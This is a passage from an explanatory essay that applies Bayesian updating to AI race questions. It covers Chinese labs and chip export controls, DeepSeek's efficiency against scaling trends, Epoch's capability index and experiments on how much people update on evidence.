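Other readers will want other inputs. This table gives the posterior for three priors and five likelihood ratios.

| Prior | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.4 | Ratio 1 | Ratio 1.25 | Ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 9% | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| 50% | 9% | 29% | 50% | 56% | 67% |
| 80% | 29% | 62% | 80% | 83% | 89% |

A person who was 80% sure of the claim about chip controls still ends at 29%. To stay at 50%, a defender who accepts the 0.5 would need a ratio of 1. They would have to believe that, even if Chinese labs trail by more than a year, there is an even chance that independent tests will put one of their cheap models closer than that. A defender who blames the tests instead has to distrust the same tests when they show China behind.

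The probability of the second claim falls so far partly because the claim specifies a length of time. The probability that "chip controls slow Chinese labs down" would hardly change, since a lab that is six months behind with the controls might have been level without them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several analysts argued DeepSeek's success strengthened the case for export controls. That view is consistent if they mean the weaker claim. For claim (a), that more computing power reliably gives better models, the likelihoods depend on how cheap people already expected models to be, based on the scaling trend.

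Percentages are a poor guide to the strength of evidence, because the same evidence moves them a lot in the middle of the scale and little at the ends. *Bayes' rule*, on the mathematics website Arbital, recommends taking logarithms of the odds, so that evidence adds instead of multiplying. In base 2 the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds. Going from 50% to 91% takes 3.3 bits, and so does going from 91% to 99%. The release provides 0.3 bits in favour of a sprint and 3.3 bits against the strong claim about chip controls, so it is about ten times as strong on the second question. Bits from several releases can safely be added only if each release provides separate evidence, which may not be true of five launches in one summer by companies that read one another's papers.

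### A release and a silence cannot both be proof

Before any evidence arrives, a forecaster can work out where each possible outcome would leave her. The average of those posteriors, each weighted by the chance of its outcome, must equal her prior. The proof is short. If H is true, it is true either with E or without it, so:

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

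Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and reasoning, named this result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. In the Chinese sprint example, a release comes in 420 of the 1,000 cases and raises the probability of a sprint to 23.8%. The other 580 cases have no release, and 100 of them are sprints, so the absence of a release lowers the probability to 17.2%. The weighted average is 0.42 × 23.8% + 0.58 × 17.2%, or 20%, which is the starting probability.

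So anyone who would count a strong release as a sign of a sprint has to count the lack of one as a sign against it. But some people take a strong Chinese model as proof that China is racing, and a quiet year as proof that it is hiding its best work. Suppose such a person puts the probability of a sprint at 20%, but would raise it to 24% after a release and 25% after a silence. Either outcome would raise the estimate, so 20% was too low. With the same chances as before, the average is 24.6%, which is the probability the person should have given at the start.

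Yudkowsky uses an example from 1631, when the priest Friedrich Spee described how courts condemned women for witchcraft. The courts took both a wicked life and a good one as proof of guilt, since witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. They also took both fear and calm as proof. Spee could see the trick because he heard many confessions, while someone who followed a single trial would hear only half of the argument. Someone who reads in the newspaper about the strong release in January and the worrying silence in August also gets only half of the argument at a time.

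In a more damaging case, Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, testified in February 1942 at a congressional hearing on Japanese Americans. He took the absence of sabotage as an ominous sign that saboteurs were waiting for a signal, according to the psychologist Robyn Dawes's account, which is repeated in Patheos' *Conceding a Point is Not a Slippery Slope* (2013).

This kind of reasoning is partly right. Suppose the 20% for a Chinese sprint consists of 10% for one that Beijing conducts openly and 10% for a secret one, and a year passes with no sign of any state project. Suppose also that the chance of seeing no sign is 1 without a sprint, 0.1 with an open sprint and 0.8 with a secret one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.8, 0.01 and 0.08, and dividing by their sum gives 90%, 1% and 9%. If there is a sprint, it is now far more likely to be secret than open. But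 the chance of any sprint has halved to about 10%, and even a secret sprint is slightly less likely than before. Similarly, Warren could have said that any saboteurs were probably disciplined, but he couldn't treat the lack of sabotage as a reason to believe they existed.

The absence of evidence for a secret project should change a probability more when the search was more likely to find one. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how countries could verify an AI agreement, concludes that a data centre with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to conceal, though nobody could rule one out. Investigators can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them. According to the study, much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for and roughly limit the largest hidden cluster to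 that size. If searchers would have a 70% chance of finding a secret Chinese site, the 0.8 above becomes 0.3, and a year with no sign of a sprint lowers the probability of any sprint to about 5%.

Conservation of expected evidence also explains why people who are confident in a claim should expect their confidence to usually rise a little and occasionally fall a lot. Someone who is 90% confident in the strong claim about chip controls should see about a 10% chance that a cheap near-frontier model will appear. Her confidence should rise only to 94% if none appears, but fall to 47% if one does.

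### Surprise is not the same as weight

The more surprising a result is, the more it should raise the probability of a theory, provided that the theory guarantees the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of Arthur Eddington's 1919 expeditions, which observed that the sun bends starlight, as Einstein's theory of general relativity implied. In such cases, the theory's posterior is its prior divided by the probability of the result. A theory with a prior of 10% rises to 20% if people gave the result a 50% chance, and to 80% if they gave it a 12.5% chance.

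The surprise in 1919 was evidence for Einstein's theory because the result was unlikely only if he was wrong. Many surprising events are about equally unlikely under every hypothesis. Nobody would have predicted a training cost of exactly $5.576 million for DeepSeek's V3, but the exact figure is not evidence of whether China is sprinting. Suppose a forecaster had thought a cheap near-frontier model a tenth as likely as in the first case, with a probability of 0.05 if China is sprinting and 0.04 if it isn't. She would have been astonished when the model came out, but the ratio would still be 1.25 and her posterior would still be 24%.

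An unsurprising event can be equally weak evidence. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, an experiment provides little information if every hypothesis predicts its result equally well. Alibaba's stated aim of building AGI is consistent with a state sprint, but also with commercial rivalry.

How much an event should change a person's estimate also depends on what they already know. People who had missed DeepSeek's V3 report had reason to revise their views more after R1 than people who had read it.

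### Reports that might be wrong

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows for certain that the release happened and how the model performed. Usually she has only a press release, so she can't be sure. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's standard example of this problem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, is a gambler who believes that a horse called Mudrunner runs very well on a muddy course. The gambler sees dark clouds and thinks the course will probably be muddy, but she can't calculate as if that were certain.

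Jeffrey's rule is to work out the posterior for each possibility and average them, using the new probability of the evidence, q:

new P(H) = q × P(H | E) + (1 − q) × P(H | not E)

Suppose a Chinese company announces a cheap model close to the frontier, but nobody independent has tested it. A forecaster starts with a 50% probability for the strong claim about chip controls. She thinks such a model has a 5% chance of existing if the claim is true and a 50% chance if it is false, so her initial probability that it exists is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 27.5%. If tests confirm the model, her probability for the claim should fall to 9%. If there is no such model, it should rise to 66%, because the absence of one is evidence for the claim. Now suppose companies make this kind of announcement 90% of the time when they have such a model and 30% of the time when they don't. The likelihood ratio is 3,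 so Bayes' rule raises q, the probability that the model exists, from 27.5% to 53%. Her new probability for the claim is 0.53 × 9% + 0.47 × 66%, or about 35%, compared with 9% if tests had confirmed the model.

Using a source's reliability as q is a common mistake, because q also depends on how likely the event was beforehand. A source that is right 90% of the time doesn't make everything it reports 90% likely. CAISI's results for V4 Pro fell well short of DeepSeek's claims, so a company's announcement deserves only a modest ratio. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites evidence that Westerners have also tended to overestimate Chinese progress.

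Jeffrey's rule assumes that the report changes only the probability of E, not what E would imply. That assumption can fail. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues for a different rule when people learn both that something is true and how it came to be true. One example is the claim that chip controls will slow Chinese labs badly once their old chips wear out. After a Chinese lab releases a strong model, that claim might be 60% likely if the lab bought its chips before the controls covered them, and 20% likely if it bought them afterwards. If both histories are equally likely, the claim is 40% likely. A report that makes the early purchase 90% likely raises the claim to 56%, even though the model is no better or worse than before. DeepSeek bought its H800s before the controls covered them.

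### When nothing on the list predicted the event

Bayes' rule divides probability among the hypotheses a person has thought of, so it can mislead someone who has overlooked one. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five test positive. The chance of that is one in ten billion with precautions and about one in 3,000 without, so the result favours a careless kitchen by more than three million to one. But a sensible inspector would also suspect that her test strips are contaminated. If she gives contamination a prior probability of even 1%, and it would turn every test positive, its probability rises to 98%.

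Her warning sign was that every hypothesis on her list made the result very improbable. Wenmackers and Romeijn would have her include a catch-all hypothesis from the start, to cover whatever she hasn't thought of. When she thinks of the strips, she separates that hypothesis from the catch-all, which shrinks. The ratio between the probabilities of the two original hypotheses doesn't change. But a catch-all has no content, so nobody can say how likely the evidence would be if it were true. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore use sets of probabilities instead of a single figure.

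An analyst in late 2024 might give a 30% probability to smuggled chips keeping Chinese AI labs close to the frontier, 60% to a chip shortage leaving them far behind, and 10% to something else. Then a lab publishes a near-frontier model and a detailed account of training it on about 2,000 legally exported chips. She thinks this had a 5% chance of happening if the smuggling idea was right and a 2% chance if the shortage idea was. Smuggling was half as likely as a shortage before, and is now slightly more likely, by five to four. As Arbital explains with a list of murder suspects, this ratio holds whatever she assumes about the remaining possibilities. If the event had a 10% to 50% chance under "something else", that option now has a probability between 27% and 65%. She can't be more precise than that, but she knows she should look for a third idea, such as efficient design.

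The physics paper *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) formally models how evidence should change belief in supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the standard theory of particles. For each piece of evidence that supersymmetry or a rival theory could explain, it includes a hypothesis that some other new theory explains the evidence instead. How much a result raises the probability of supersymmetry depends on how plausible those alternatives were beforehand. Likewise, each strong AI model makes a Chinese sprint seem more likely to an analyst who has forgotten that commercial competition could also explain the model's strength.

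Adding a hypothesis late raises a further difficulty, which the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980. Physicists rightly counted Mercury's odd orbit in favour of Einstein's theory of gravity, although astronomers had known about the orbit for decades. But once people know that something happened, its probability is 1, and updating on it again changes nothing, so it seems that old evidence can never support a new theory. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) answers that the useful comparison is between rival theories, in this case between how probable the orbit was under Einstein's theory and how probable it was under Newton's.

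The same work warns that this comparison can make a theory look better supported than it is if someone has fitted the theory to the facts. Suppose that after R1 came out, an analyst proposes that DeepSeek had planned all along to release it in the week of Trump's inauguration. On that hypothesis the timing was certain, while a release by chance had a 1 in 52 chance of falling in that week of the year, so the likelihood ratio is 52. But before the event, she might have given 5% to the idea that DeepSeek would pick some week for political reasons. With no reason to favour any week, each gets 5%/52. The factors of 52 cancel, and the posterior is exactly 5%. The timing supports the theory only if the inauguration was a likely choice in advance. If DeepSeek, when choosing a week for political reasons, would have picked that one one time in five, the posterior is about 35%.

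*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives each hypothesis a prior of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Writing the facts directly into a hypothesis makes the program longer, and every extra bit halves the prior. Nobody can calculate K for a theory about Beijing, but an analyst can notice when someone has added a new detail to the theory to fit each new fact.

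Ordinary Bayesian updating guarantees that, with enough data, a person's predictions will come to agree with the true hypothesis. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded bayesianism* (2022) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded method loses this guarantee, because an endless supply of false theories, each fitted to past data, could prevent that agreement. The proposed repair is to judge a new hypothesis only on data that arrive after it is proposed. This is safe, but under this rule Einstein's theory would have gained no support from Mercury's orbit, which was already known. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) shows that when people learn of a possibility unrelated to anything they had considered, even an extended version of Bayes' rule places almost no limits on what they should then believe.

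### Are the likelihoods invented?

The obvious objection is that the 0.5 and the 0.4 are made up, and that arithmetic can't improve a guess. The likelihoods for the American death rates came from census-like data. Scientists often design experiments so that people who disagree about a theory can still agree on how strongly it predicts each result. But we have no record of a hundred state sprints for AGI, so we can't count how many produced cheap public models.

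The complaint is right that the guesses can't support a precise answer, but the conclusion often holds even when the guesses change a lot. If the forecaster can't tell whether a sprint makes a public release more or less likely, and allows any ratio from 0.8 to 1.25, her posterior lies between 17% and 24%. The release should therefore not change her mind much, even though she doesn't know the exact ratio.

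A single likelihood can also limit the update. If Chinese companies had a 40% chance of producing such a model without a sprint, the likelihood ratio can't be above 2.5, because the chance with a sprint can't exceed 100%. From a prior of 20%, the release can then raise the probability of a sprint to at most about 38%. Going from 20% to 80% requires a ratio of 16. A commentator who makes that jump implicitly assumes that ordinary commercial competition had at most about a 6% chance of producing the model. Other people can dispute that assumption with evidence about the companies' staff, chips and earlier models.

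Some likelihoods can be partly measured too. The 0.05 in the second case is mostly a guess about how often tests make a lagging model look close, which repeated private testing can improve. Priors are harder to settle. Philosophers who accept Bayes' rule still disagree about whether anything beyond consistency limits a reasonable person's prior. If a hawk at 60% and a sceptic at 20% both accept a ratio of 1.25 for the release, both estimates rise, to 65% and 24%, but they stay about as far apart as before.

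A more serious weakness is that people usually choose the likelihoods after the event. By February 2025, it was easy to feel that R1 had been predictable. Someone who wanted to keep the strong claim about chip controls could decide that R1 had always had a 0.4 chance under that claim, which gives a ratio of 0.8 and a posterior of 44%. The arithmetic would be correct, and nobody could tell that the 0.4 was new unless a figure had been written down before the release.

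## Did cheaper models break the scaling trend, or follow it?

DeepSeek's V3 probably used less compute than the trend predicted, but the gap was too small to show that the trend had broken. Developers had been cutting the compute needed for a given capability every year, so models that needed less of it were bound to appear. V3 could be surprising only if it used less than the trend predicted for a model of its quality in December 2024. To judge that fairly, a forecaster has to write down the compute they expect, and their uncertainty about it, before looking at the new model.

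### What the trend predicted for V3

The prediction needs an earlier model to start from, the time since its release and a yearly efficiency factor. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It has never published the model's training compute, but outsiders estimate about 2 × 10^25 operations. V3 came out 1.8 years later, and the parameter and token counts in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* imply that it used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixth as many.

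If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability should fall by a factor of g^1.8 over 1.8 years. That is a factor of about 7 if g is 3, 12 if g is 4, and 25 if g is 6. By this simple comparison, V3 was slightly disappointing.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and others, gave the best published estimate available when V3 came out. It studied models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, halving about every eight months (95% interval: five to 14 months). From this, a forecaster in December 2024 could have predicted a fall of about sevenfold over 1.8 years, and probably between threefold and twentyfold. V3's sixfold fall was close to that central estimate.

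### Correcting for the better model

The simple comparison is unfair to V3, which was more capable than GPT-4. Correcting for this requires a common scale for models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As with CAISI's scale, a result depends on the gap between a model's capability C and a test's difficulty D, but here each benchmark also has its own slope α:

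score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 4, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common. The method simplifies by treating capability as a single number. Claude models, for example, score higher than the fit predicts on a coding benchmark and lower on one that uses images.

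The public index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In September 2026 Epoch AI listed GPT-4 at 126.2 and V3 at 133.1, 6.9 points higher.

Points can be converted into compute using Ho and colleagues' estimates of scaling within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by 0.39 units, or about 9.2 points on the public index. At that rate, V3's lead over GPT-4 equals the gain from about 5.7 times the compute. With GPT-4's methods, a model as good as V3 would have needed about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. V3 used about 1/34 of that, so efficiency improved about sevenfold a year.

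The correction changes the answer. For each yearly gain, the table shows the time between V3's release and the date when that gain would have produced the same fall in compute.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Predicted fall over 1.8 years | V3 uncorrected (fall of 6) | V3 corrected (fall of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 2 months late | 17 months early |
| 4 | 12 | 6 months late | 9 months early |
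| 6 | 25 | 10 months late | 2 months early |

Some correction is clearly right, but its size is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% intervals are 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and 128.6 to 135.6 for V3. If the errors are independent, V3's lead could be 1 to 13 points, and the corrected fall could be about 8-fold to 150-fold. The conversion from points to compute and the estimate for GPT-4 add more uncertainty.

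V3 was about 1.6 standard deviations more efficient than predicted, measured on a logarithmic scale and counting only the uncertainty in the 2024 estimate and the two index scores. If the trend was intact, a model would do at least that well about one time in 20. That would be fairly strong evidence against the trend if someone had picked V3 at random, but people picked it because it was cheap. Companies had released dozens of models by then, so we would expect a few to do that well by chance.

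The close match with the sixfold rate is also not an independent check, because Ho and colleagues published that rate a year after V3 came out and used the same Llama data to calculate it.

### Amodei's expected curve

A week after R1 came out, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, apparently counting both better hardware and better methods. A model equal to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should therefore have been three to four times cheaper by then. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so half their compute would have been enough to match it. Together, the two factors imply a cost about eight times lower, and he thought V3 was "on-trend at best".

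Amodei wrote that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. If training costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 in that time. Doubling this to account for V3's lower quality gives 4.5 to 6.3, somewhat less than his figure of eight. V3's final training run cost $5.6 million, so V3 was no better than the trend if Sonnet cost less than about $25 million to train, and ahead of it if Sonnet cost more than about $35 million. Amodei put Sonnet's training cost at a few tens of millions of dollars but declined to give the exact figure.

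His judgement of V3's quality matters more. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scored 3 points higher than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and nearly 4 points higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Three points correspond to about a factor of two in compute, which suggests his correction was roughly the right size but in the wrong direction. With the correction reversed, the trend predicts that V3 would cost about the same as Sonnet or slightly less, which puts V3 well ahead of the trend. In his defence, an updated Sonnet from October 2024 scored a point higher than V3, and he said that Sonnet remained much better at real-world coding, which benchmarks may not capture well.

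Amodei had an interest in the conclusion, since DeepSeek was a competitor and he wanted tighter chip controls. *DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies*, a reply posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated his essay as worrying news for companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. A drop in cost that is exactly on trend can still hurt these companies, because they have little time to earn back what they spent on training a model if a rival can routinely match it a year later for an eighth of the cost.

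On the forum LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* made two other objections. The first was that Amodei had played down R1-Zero, a version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first being trained on worked examples. The reader quoted the team behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, who thought R1-Zero was more important than R1. The second was that if leading models cost only $10 million to $100 million to train, it was hard to see why anyone expected Nvidia to sell so many chips. Amodei's essay partly answers the second objection. Companies use most of their chips for research and larger models, and he cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek itself had 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion.

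R1-Zero is a better objection, because the cheap gains came from reinforcement learning. R1 scored 139.7 on the index, 6.6 points above V3, after a final training stage that cost $294,000. By the Llama conversion, that stage did as much as a fivefold increase in compute. Amodei wrote that companies had only just begun to scale up such training, so small sums bought large improvements. He predicted that once everyone had scaled it up further, several companies would no longer be able to produce good reasoning models. That prediction has not held up well. In July and August 2026, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released models that scored between 154 and 158, when the best American model scored 162.5.

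### How fast is efficiency improving?

Estimates of the yearly gain have risen since V3, but they also measure different things.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 6 is for models at the frontier of capability. Their estimate for models using the best methods of their time, whatever their size, is 9. Both estimates have very wide ranges because nobody knows precisely how much compute alone contributes. The two older Llama generations imply yearly gains of 4 or 5, while Llama 3.1 implies 20. The Llama 3.1 figure is higher because that generation gained less from extra compute than its predecessors, so better methods must explain more of the progress.

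The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through those records. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on an average weighted by the author's judgement.

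| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | First phase of training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Amodei | A guess from January 2025 | 4 | None given |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the frontier of capability | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200, around a forecast of 20 |

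MIRI's rate is for matching an existing model, which is easier than going first. A company that is catching up knows that it can be done, and can often copy published methods or train on the stronger model's answers. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models for that reason. Some of the catching up may also be illusory, if developers tune small models to the tests. And reasoning models do more computing when they answer a question, which training compute doesn't include.

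A deeper criticism is that efficiency may not improve at any single rate. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports tests of individual innovations, most of which gave small compute savings that together come to less than a factor of ten. Most of the gain in the past decade came from innovations that save more compute as training runs get larger. Suppose a method cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 in a small run and 10 in a large one. A company that adopts it and then moves from small runs to large ones will seem to have made a fivefold algorithmic advance, even though it has only bought more chips.

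*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author says he is no expert on the subject, rejects the exponential claims of both Epoch AI and Amodei. One of its checks is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 and costs 600 times less to train. That means the training cost fell by a factor of 2.5 a year over about seven years, including the savings from better chips. This rate is well below the other estimates, but MIT FutureTech's finding would predict that for so small a model, and the result is weaker evidence about models 10,000 times larger.

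### Leaders, followers and timelines

A more efficient method helps the company in front and the companies behind it. If a method saves everyone a factor of five, a leader with ten times a follower's compute still has ten times as much, and is still about 9 points ahead on the index. But the follower now reaches any given level sooner. If both have the same methods, its lag in years is:

lag = log R / log g

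where R is the leader's advantage in compute and g is the yearly efficiency gain. With R = 10, the lag is about 25 months if g is 3, 15 months if g is 6, and nine months if g is 20.

Which side gains more depends on how much compute the method saves at different scales. If it cuts the follower's compute needs by a factor of 3 and the leader's by a factor of 10, the leader's tenfold advantage in compute becomes equivalent to a 33-fold one, and the gap widens from 9 points to 14. If the method works best with little compute, or if the leader already had it, the follower gains more. The leader also has to learn about the method, which was easy in DeepSeek's case because DeepSeek published its own.

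Inventing methods may itself take a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago reviewed past advances and found that the largest needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that restricting a country's access to advanced chips could slow it down considerably if new methods depend on them, but will achieve much less if they don't.

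The lag formula offers a rough test. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that DeepSeek was within a factor of two or three of the major American companies in chips. An R of 2.5 and a g of 6 give a lag of six months, in the middle of the four to eight months that independent tests found in mid-2026. But he also expected the gap in chips to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres. A gap of a factor of ten would have given a lag of 15 months, longer than the tests found. Perhaps the gap grew less than he expected. Distillation may also have shortened the lag, or catching up may be as fast as MIRI thinks.

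Only the unexpected part of an efficiency gain should change a timeline forecast, because a forecast based on past progress already includes the usual yearly improvement. By the corrected figures, V3 used about 2.8 times less compute than Amodei's fourfold rate predicted. A one-off gain of that size is equivalent to about 4 points on the index. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so V3 should have brought forecast dates forward by three or four months at most. Even that assumes that the American companies didn't already have equivalent methods. A forecaster who expected efficiency to improve permanently at the faster rate would have to bring the dates forward further, but there is little evidence for this in the index, which did not rise faster after V3.

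### Does efficiency reduce the demand for chips?

Investors who sold Nvidia shares in January 2025 expected cheaper models to reduce chip sales. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed the opposite effect with coal. More efficient steam engines made steam power cheaper, people found more uses for it, and Britain burned more coal.

Total demand for compute rises only if use grows faster than efficiency. Suppose each task needs a sixth as much compute as before. If people then run ten times as many tasks, total demand rises by two thirds. If they run only four times as many, it falls by a third.

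The history of computers mostly supports Jevons. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers still grew from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1% in 2000. That trend didn't continue, so cheaper computing doesn't guarantee ever-higher spending.

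Amodei claims that AI companies put all their savings into smarter models, because a smarter model is worth much more. This is true as long as extra compute still buys a valuable improvement and someone will pay for it. Demand would fall if customers found the existing models good enough, if larger training runs stopped helping, or if investors ran out of money. "All" is also an exaggeration. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it raised the score on a test of long programming tasks from 56.3% to 69.9% and cut the price. Customers got part of the gain, though a lower price can also mean a lower profit.

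### What would count against the scaling premise

The index is the best record of progress since DeepSeek. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, in a nearly straight line, since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Among models without reasoning training, the top score rose by only 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the acceleration to April 2024. Both dates are before V3, so DeepSeek can't have caused the acceleration.

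The line has also passed a small test. Epoch AI fitted it to the record-setting models up to June 2026, using data from 1 September. It predicted that a new record on 3 September would score 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra that day, and it scored 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The line predicts a record of about 170 at the end of December 2026, with an interval of 166 to 176. If Astra's score were still the record then, it would be just below that range.

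A steady rise shows that cheap models didn't coincide with a slowdown at the frontier, but not how much of the rise came from compute, which is what claim (a) in the race narrative is about. Ho and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of compute's share. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and they attribute about 0.3 of that to better methods. The remaining 0.25 is what the Llama conversion would predict if companies increased their training compute about 4.5 times a year. Compute would then account for a little under half of the progress. If training compute stopped growing, the index would still rise by about 7 points a year, and a 30-point improvement would take more than four years instead of about two.

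Some evidence suggests that compute matters less than this. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) says that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, and that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% in under a year. GPT-4.5 is harder to explain. OpenAI called it its largest model when it came out in February 2025, and it scored 137.6, the highest of any model without reasoning training. A month later, DeepSeek improved the last stages of V3's training and scored 137.1 with the same small base model.

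Neither case refutes the premise that more compute reliably helps, because that premise allows other things to help too. The direct test is to train models of different sizes in the same way, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, using roughly the same amount of text for each. The model with 8 billion parameters scored 115.4 on the index, the one with 70 billion scored 125.5, and the one with 405 billion scored 129.0. More compute helped each time, though the last sixfold increase added only 3.5 points, about half of what the average conversion predicts. The intervals on these scores are several points wide, so the decline in returns may not be real.

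If several developers ran this kind of comparison at today's much larger sizes, and the biggest models were no better than those trained with a tenth of the compute, that would be strong evidence against the scaling premise. So would a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute leading the index for a year or more without training on their outputs. A cheap model that trails the leaders by six months is not strong evidence against it, because rising efficiency would produce such models even if the premise were true.

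## Do people update too little or too much?

In experiments, people usually update too little when the evidence is strong and too much when it is weak. In a four-year forecasting tournament, the most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps, but small steps seem to be more a sign of skill than a cause of it. Nearly all of this research uses questions whose answers are known within months, so it gives only indirect guidance on AGI.

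### Two bags of chips

Psychologists began measuring how much people update in the 1960s, using a task in which Bayes' rule gives an exact answer. An experimenter has two bags of poker chips. One has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other has the reverse. She picks a bag by tossing a coin, then draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. The participant then estimates how likely it is that she picked the mostly red bag.

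Each red chip multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount. The four blue chips cancel four of the red ones, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. The psychologist Ward Edwards reported in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968) that most people say between 70% and 80%. Someone who says 75% is giving odds of 3 to 1, which uses 1.6 of the 4.9 bits of evidence the chips provided, or about a third.

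Phillips and Edwards (1966) ran three experiments of this kind in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*. Participants usually updated their estimates less than Bayes' rule required. The shortfall didn't depend on the starting probabilities or on how much data participants had seen. But it shrank when each piece of data was less informative, as it would be if the two bags held more similar mixtures.

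Part of this caution could be reasonable, since participants might not trust the experimenter. If they think there is a 10% chance that she is calling out colours at random, the correct answer falls from 97% to 92%. But to justify an answer of 75%, they would have to put that chance at about 46%, which is a lot of distrust for a poker-chip experiment.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Many later experiments also found conservatism, but few of them used weak evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) cites a review of 21 papers in this tradition. Whenever participants in those studies saw a single draw from one of two bags with mirror-image mixtures, each mixture was at least as uneven as 60/40.

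In March 2021 they gave 500 people a similar task with a much wider range of evidence. A computer picked one of two decks at random and showed one card from it. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, in mirror-image proportions from almost even to about 95/5. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made the sums hard to do mentally.

On average, participants responded to evidence of strength S as if its strength were 0.88 × S^0.76, where S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The table applies this formula to five decks.

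| Share of the deck in its main suit, and correct answer | Likelihood ratio | Answer from the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 | 52% |
| 55% | 1.22 | 56% |
| 64% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 80% | 4 | 76% |
| 95% | 19 | 88% |

Participants treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as informative. They didn't overreact to weak cards just because they were reluctant to leave their answer unchanged, since 96% of them correctly said 50% when the two decks were identical.

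Augenblick and colleagues think people can usually tell which way evidence points but not how strong it is, so they assume it is moderately strong. The distortion was larger among people who did badly on a test of reflective thinking, and it shrank with practice, which fits this explanation.

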